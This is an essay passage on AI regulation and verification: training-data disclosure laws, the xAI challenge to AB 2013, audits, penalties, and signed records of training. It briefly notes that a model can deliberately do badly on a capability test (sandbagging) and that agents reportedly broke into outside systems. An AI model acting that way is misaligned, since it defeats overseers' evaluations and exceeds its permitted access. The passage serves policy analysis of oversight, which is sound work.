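AB 2013 requires something similar for any generative AI system offered to Californians since 2022. California's *Civil Code section 3111* lists 12 topics for a "high-level summary", including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether they contain copyrighted material. D could truthfully answer "yes" to the last question without telling the novelist anything. A company that had distilled Claude would also have to disclose that it used synthetic data, but that item doesn't require it to name the model that generated the data.

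*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes how OpenAI's disclosure puts the data for all its systems into a few broad groups, such as public material and data from partners. A reader can't connect any dataset to a particular model, let alone to particular weights. Neither law makes developers list what they left out, so "trained without dataset X" remains a voluntary claim.

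### The challenge to AB 2013

xAI sued to block AB 2013 in December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI's complaint that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". xAI also argued that the law is too vague and violates the First Amendment by compelling speech.

A federal judge refused in March to suspend the law while the case continues. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) explains that xAI had described trade secrets in general terms without identifying anything distinctive about its own data. The judge saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on free-speech grounds, but an injunction requires that it be likely to win. California argues that the summaries are ordinary product information, which the state has more freedom to require.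 The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation, sides with California in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).

The appeal court heard arguments on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November, so the duty still applies. Lawfare says the ruling may shape how courts treat other AI transparency laws, which would presumably include any future law that requires signed records.

### Safety reports and the security of weights

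SB 53 and the Illinois act deal with catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing these risks and, with each new frontier model, a summary of its risk assessments and their results. The developer therefore has to publish some evaluation results, but not the model's score on a maths benchmark.

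Both acts apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most duties fall on companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that about 30 models will pass the computing threshold by 2027, up from a handful today. The computing total includes the original training run and later fine-tuning. A company that builds on someone else's model therefore needs to know how much computing went into the original, so whether the law applies can depend on a provenance claim. As Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note, enforcement of such thresholds depends on what developers report about themselves.

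Both acts mention weights only as something to protect. In its framework, the developer has to describe how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorized modification or transfer. This rule doesn't address where the weights came from, so if D had copied a rival's weights, it could comply by guarding its copy well. Theft is a reportable "critical safety incident" only in limited cases, for example if it results in death or injury. If a competitor obtained a developer's weights and no such harm followed, the developer might not have to tell the state.

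The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* goes further than SB 53 by requiring summaries in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims". This makes claims easier to collect and compare, but it doesn't show whether the reported scores are true. A hash of the tested weights in the same file would have been more useful.

The other addition is a yearly audit by an auditor with no financial interest in the developer. The auditor must get all the materials it reasonably needs, and it signs the report. It checks compliance with rules that include a ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so it has a reason to compare published test results with the underlying records. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from self-reporting to independent verification. That description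 is fair if "verification" has its everyday meaning, although nobody knows the error rate of an auditor's judgement.

The developer may forbid the auditor from copying materials or even taking notes. If the auditor can't write down a hash, a later reader may not be able to tell which files or weights the auditor saw.

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) adds that the Trump administration strongly opposes such state laws, so the act could still face trouble before the first audits.

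### What penalties, inspectors and witnesses add

A signature binds D to its statement but carries no penalty if the statement is false. SB 53 and the Illinois act both penalize developers for false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. For other false claims, such as a false benchmark score, a state would have to rely on general consumer-protection law, which is also the likely way to enforce AB 2013.

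The size of the penalty matters a lot. Suppose D has a turnover of €50 billion and a 10% chance of getting caught in a lie. The EU's maximum fine would be €1.5 billion, so D's expected fine would be €150 million. Under the Illinois act, the expected fine for a first violation would be $100,000, which is trivial for a company that spends $100 million on a training run. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports that a bill in the US Senate would allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day, so after five days the fine for one violation could exceed Illinois' limit for a first violation.

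Inspectors can also examine evidence that no hash covers, such as the licence for a file that D labels as licensed. Courts can too. In a lawsuit that authors brought against Anthropic, the evidence showed that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated books. Membership inference could not have established where those copies came from. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case.

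The AI Office has already used its power to ask developers for more than they offered. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents broke into outside systems, because it judged the companies' voluntary documents insufficient. Some legal experts dispute whether the AI Act covers those incidents. The office's capacity is also limited, as the whole unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

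Whistleblowers can reveal unrecorded training runs, the hardest gap in the technical methods, because the engineers who worked on a run know about it. SB 53 and the Illinois act forbid developers from silencing or punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act, but they protect only staff responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents. That probably leaves out most people who prepare training data. An engineer in California who knew that an AB 2013 summary was false could instead rely on an older state law that protects employees who report violations of law in general.

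### Across borders and between rivals

All these powers depend on the government being able to enforce them against the developer. The American state laws apply to any large developer, including a foreign one, whose frontier models people can use in the state. But Illinois would find it hard to audit a data centre in China or collect a fine from a company with no American assets.

The EU can at least threaten to keep models off its market. A Commission spokesman quoted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) said that in extreme cases the EU can "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". This could work against a model that runs on its developer's servers, but it would do much less about published weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

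These laws also give rivals little help in checking a developer's claims. The Illinois act gives them no right to sue, the public sees only a redacted audit report, and the EU's technical documentation goes to officials. If an American auditor cleared an American company, a Chinese competitor would have no particular reason to believe the auditor, and the same is true in reverse. The Moonshot dispute has this problem because each side would have to trust the other or the other's government.

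Governments have dealt with similar distrust over weapons, with mixed results. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues contrast the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, under which international inspectors account for nuclear material and take environmental samples, with the Biological Weapons Convention of 1975, which has no verification regime. The Soviet Union signed that convention and secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years. Like a signed release notice, a treaty without inspection shows who made the promise but not whether they kept it.

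### Agreements to slow down

Interest in verifying training grew in 2026 because prominent people in the industry began asking for ways to slow training down. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. A company that slows down loses ground to any rival that only pretends to, so an agreement to slow down needs a way to detect violations.

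Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out a more detailed plan for national legislation in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It includes outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic had made a related proposal in October that California be able to ask a court to block models that pose a serious risk, according to *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky* (Stanciuc, 2026).

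Each of these commitments would need different evidence:

| Commitment | What the developer has to show | To whom | Evidence available now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | the tested weights are the ones in use | government or evaluator | prototypes using enclaves; proofs for short requests |
| Obeying a block on training | the run isn't taking place anywhere | government | inspectors and staff; no cryptographic proof |
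| Waiting 60–90 days | the stronger model did no work on its successor | government | usage logs, which miss copies running elsewhere |
| An international limit on pace | no company or country is exceeding it | foreign governments and rivals | designs that nobody has built |

For most rows, the developer must prove that something did not happen, which is where provenance methods are weakest. During the waiting period, for example, D could keep a signed log of its new model's activity for 90 days. Even if every entry were genuine, the log would not show whether D had also run a second copy on a server without a log, or used text that the model had written earlier to train the next one.

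The rule also depends on deciding which models count as "much stronger". Developers usually want high scores, but here a low score would let D avoid the wait. An attested test doesn't solve this, since a model can deliberately do badly on it.

Amodei's plan can work despite some of these gaps because it covers only one country. An evaluator who works in D's offices can talk to staff, look at the machines and notice a project missing from the logs. An international limit is much harder to verify because few governments would let a rival's officials work inside their leading companies.

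### Accounting for the chips

The best-known earlier design for this problem is Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a DeepMind language model. Shavit wanted governments to be able to check that nobody had broken an agreed rule on large training runs. The design has three parts:

1. AI chips occasionally save a hash of the weights in their memory.
2. The developer keeps a record of each training run. When inspectors examine a sample of chips, the developer has to show that every hash they find came from a permitted run.
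3. Governments track who owns the chips, so that nobody can quietly assemble a large number of unmonitored ones.

The third part addresses undeclared runs. If a forbidden run used 1,000 of a company's 100,000 chips, inspectors who picked 299 chips at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one used in the run. This assumes that the chips' records are accurate and that the company has declared all its chips.

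Neither condition holds today. The attacks on secure enclaves showed that a chip's owner can tamper with it, and companies have bought large numbers of chips since 2023 without such tracking. The second part has progressed furthest, through the proof-of-training-data scheme that Shavit developed with Choi and Duvenaud, though the scheme has the gaps described earlier.

Rules on large training runs would also cover only part of what the July letter is about. Automated AI development includes AI agents that write code and run many small experiments, and an agent doing research uses chips in much the same way as one answering customers.

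Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that governments need a working verification method before they negotiate, because otherwise they can't seriously consider a verifiable agreement. They also object to relying on special hardware from a handful of vendors, since a country won't want its security to depend on another country's chip maker. Their frontier-training proposal, which nobody has built yet, would avoid some of that dependence.

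### Should the law require signed records?

Supporters of compulsory records consider written statements weak evidence. In *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, Aguirre and Millet (2024) argue that laws like the AI Act "rely on trusting the provider's claims" because no technical proof backs those claims. They want a trusted system to record and certify each training step. Their prototype, AICert, covered only fine-tuning, and no third party had audited it.

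A better argument for acting soon is that nobody can make these records afterwards. A law passed in 2030 won't help a court find out what D trained on in 2026. Even a simple cryptographic commitment would improve the existing laws. SB 53 and the Illinois act let developers redact parts of published documents if they keep the full version for five years. A commitment to the full version would stop a developer from rewriting it undetected during that time.

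Opponents' worries about cost are justified for the more ambitious methods, such as zero-knowledge proofs of a whole training run, but hashing takes far less computation. One server could hash 80 terabytes of text, roughly 20 trillion tokens, in about 19 hours at the speed Meiklejohn and colleagues measured for the largest Llama 3.1 model.

Trade secrets are a stronger objection to public summaries than to commitments. xAI argues that rivals could learn what data to collect from even a partial account of its sources. Pillsbury's *California legislature passes generative AI training data transparency bill* notes that AB 2013, unlike the two safety acts, has no explicit exception for trade secrets. D could open a commitment to a regulator or judge in private, but would still have to trust them to keep the secret.

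Open-weight developers object on practical grounds that the thousands of people who fine-tune and merge published models often don't know what the original developer trained on, so they couldn't supply a full record. AB 2013 has no general exemption for them and no minimum company size. The EU exempts most open-source models from the technical documentation requirement, but not from the public summary. A law on signed records could similarly put the main duty on the largest original developers and require everyone else only to name the parent model by its hash. Some would name the wrong parent, but the result would be no worse than the unsigned tags on Hugging Face.

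The hardest objection to answer is that compulsory records may give false assurance. Officials with little time may see a valid signature or enclave report and stop asking questions, even though D could have signed a false label or forged the report. The risk is greatest if the law treats a valid record as proof of compliance, because lying would then be safer for D than it is now. The strongest case is therefore for a modest requirement that large developers publish dated hashes of their weights, along with commitments to their data and test records, and remain liable if what they committed to is false.
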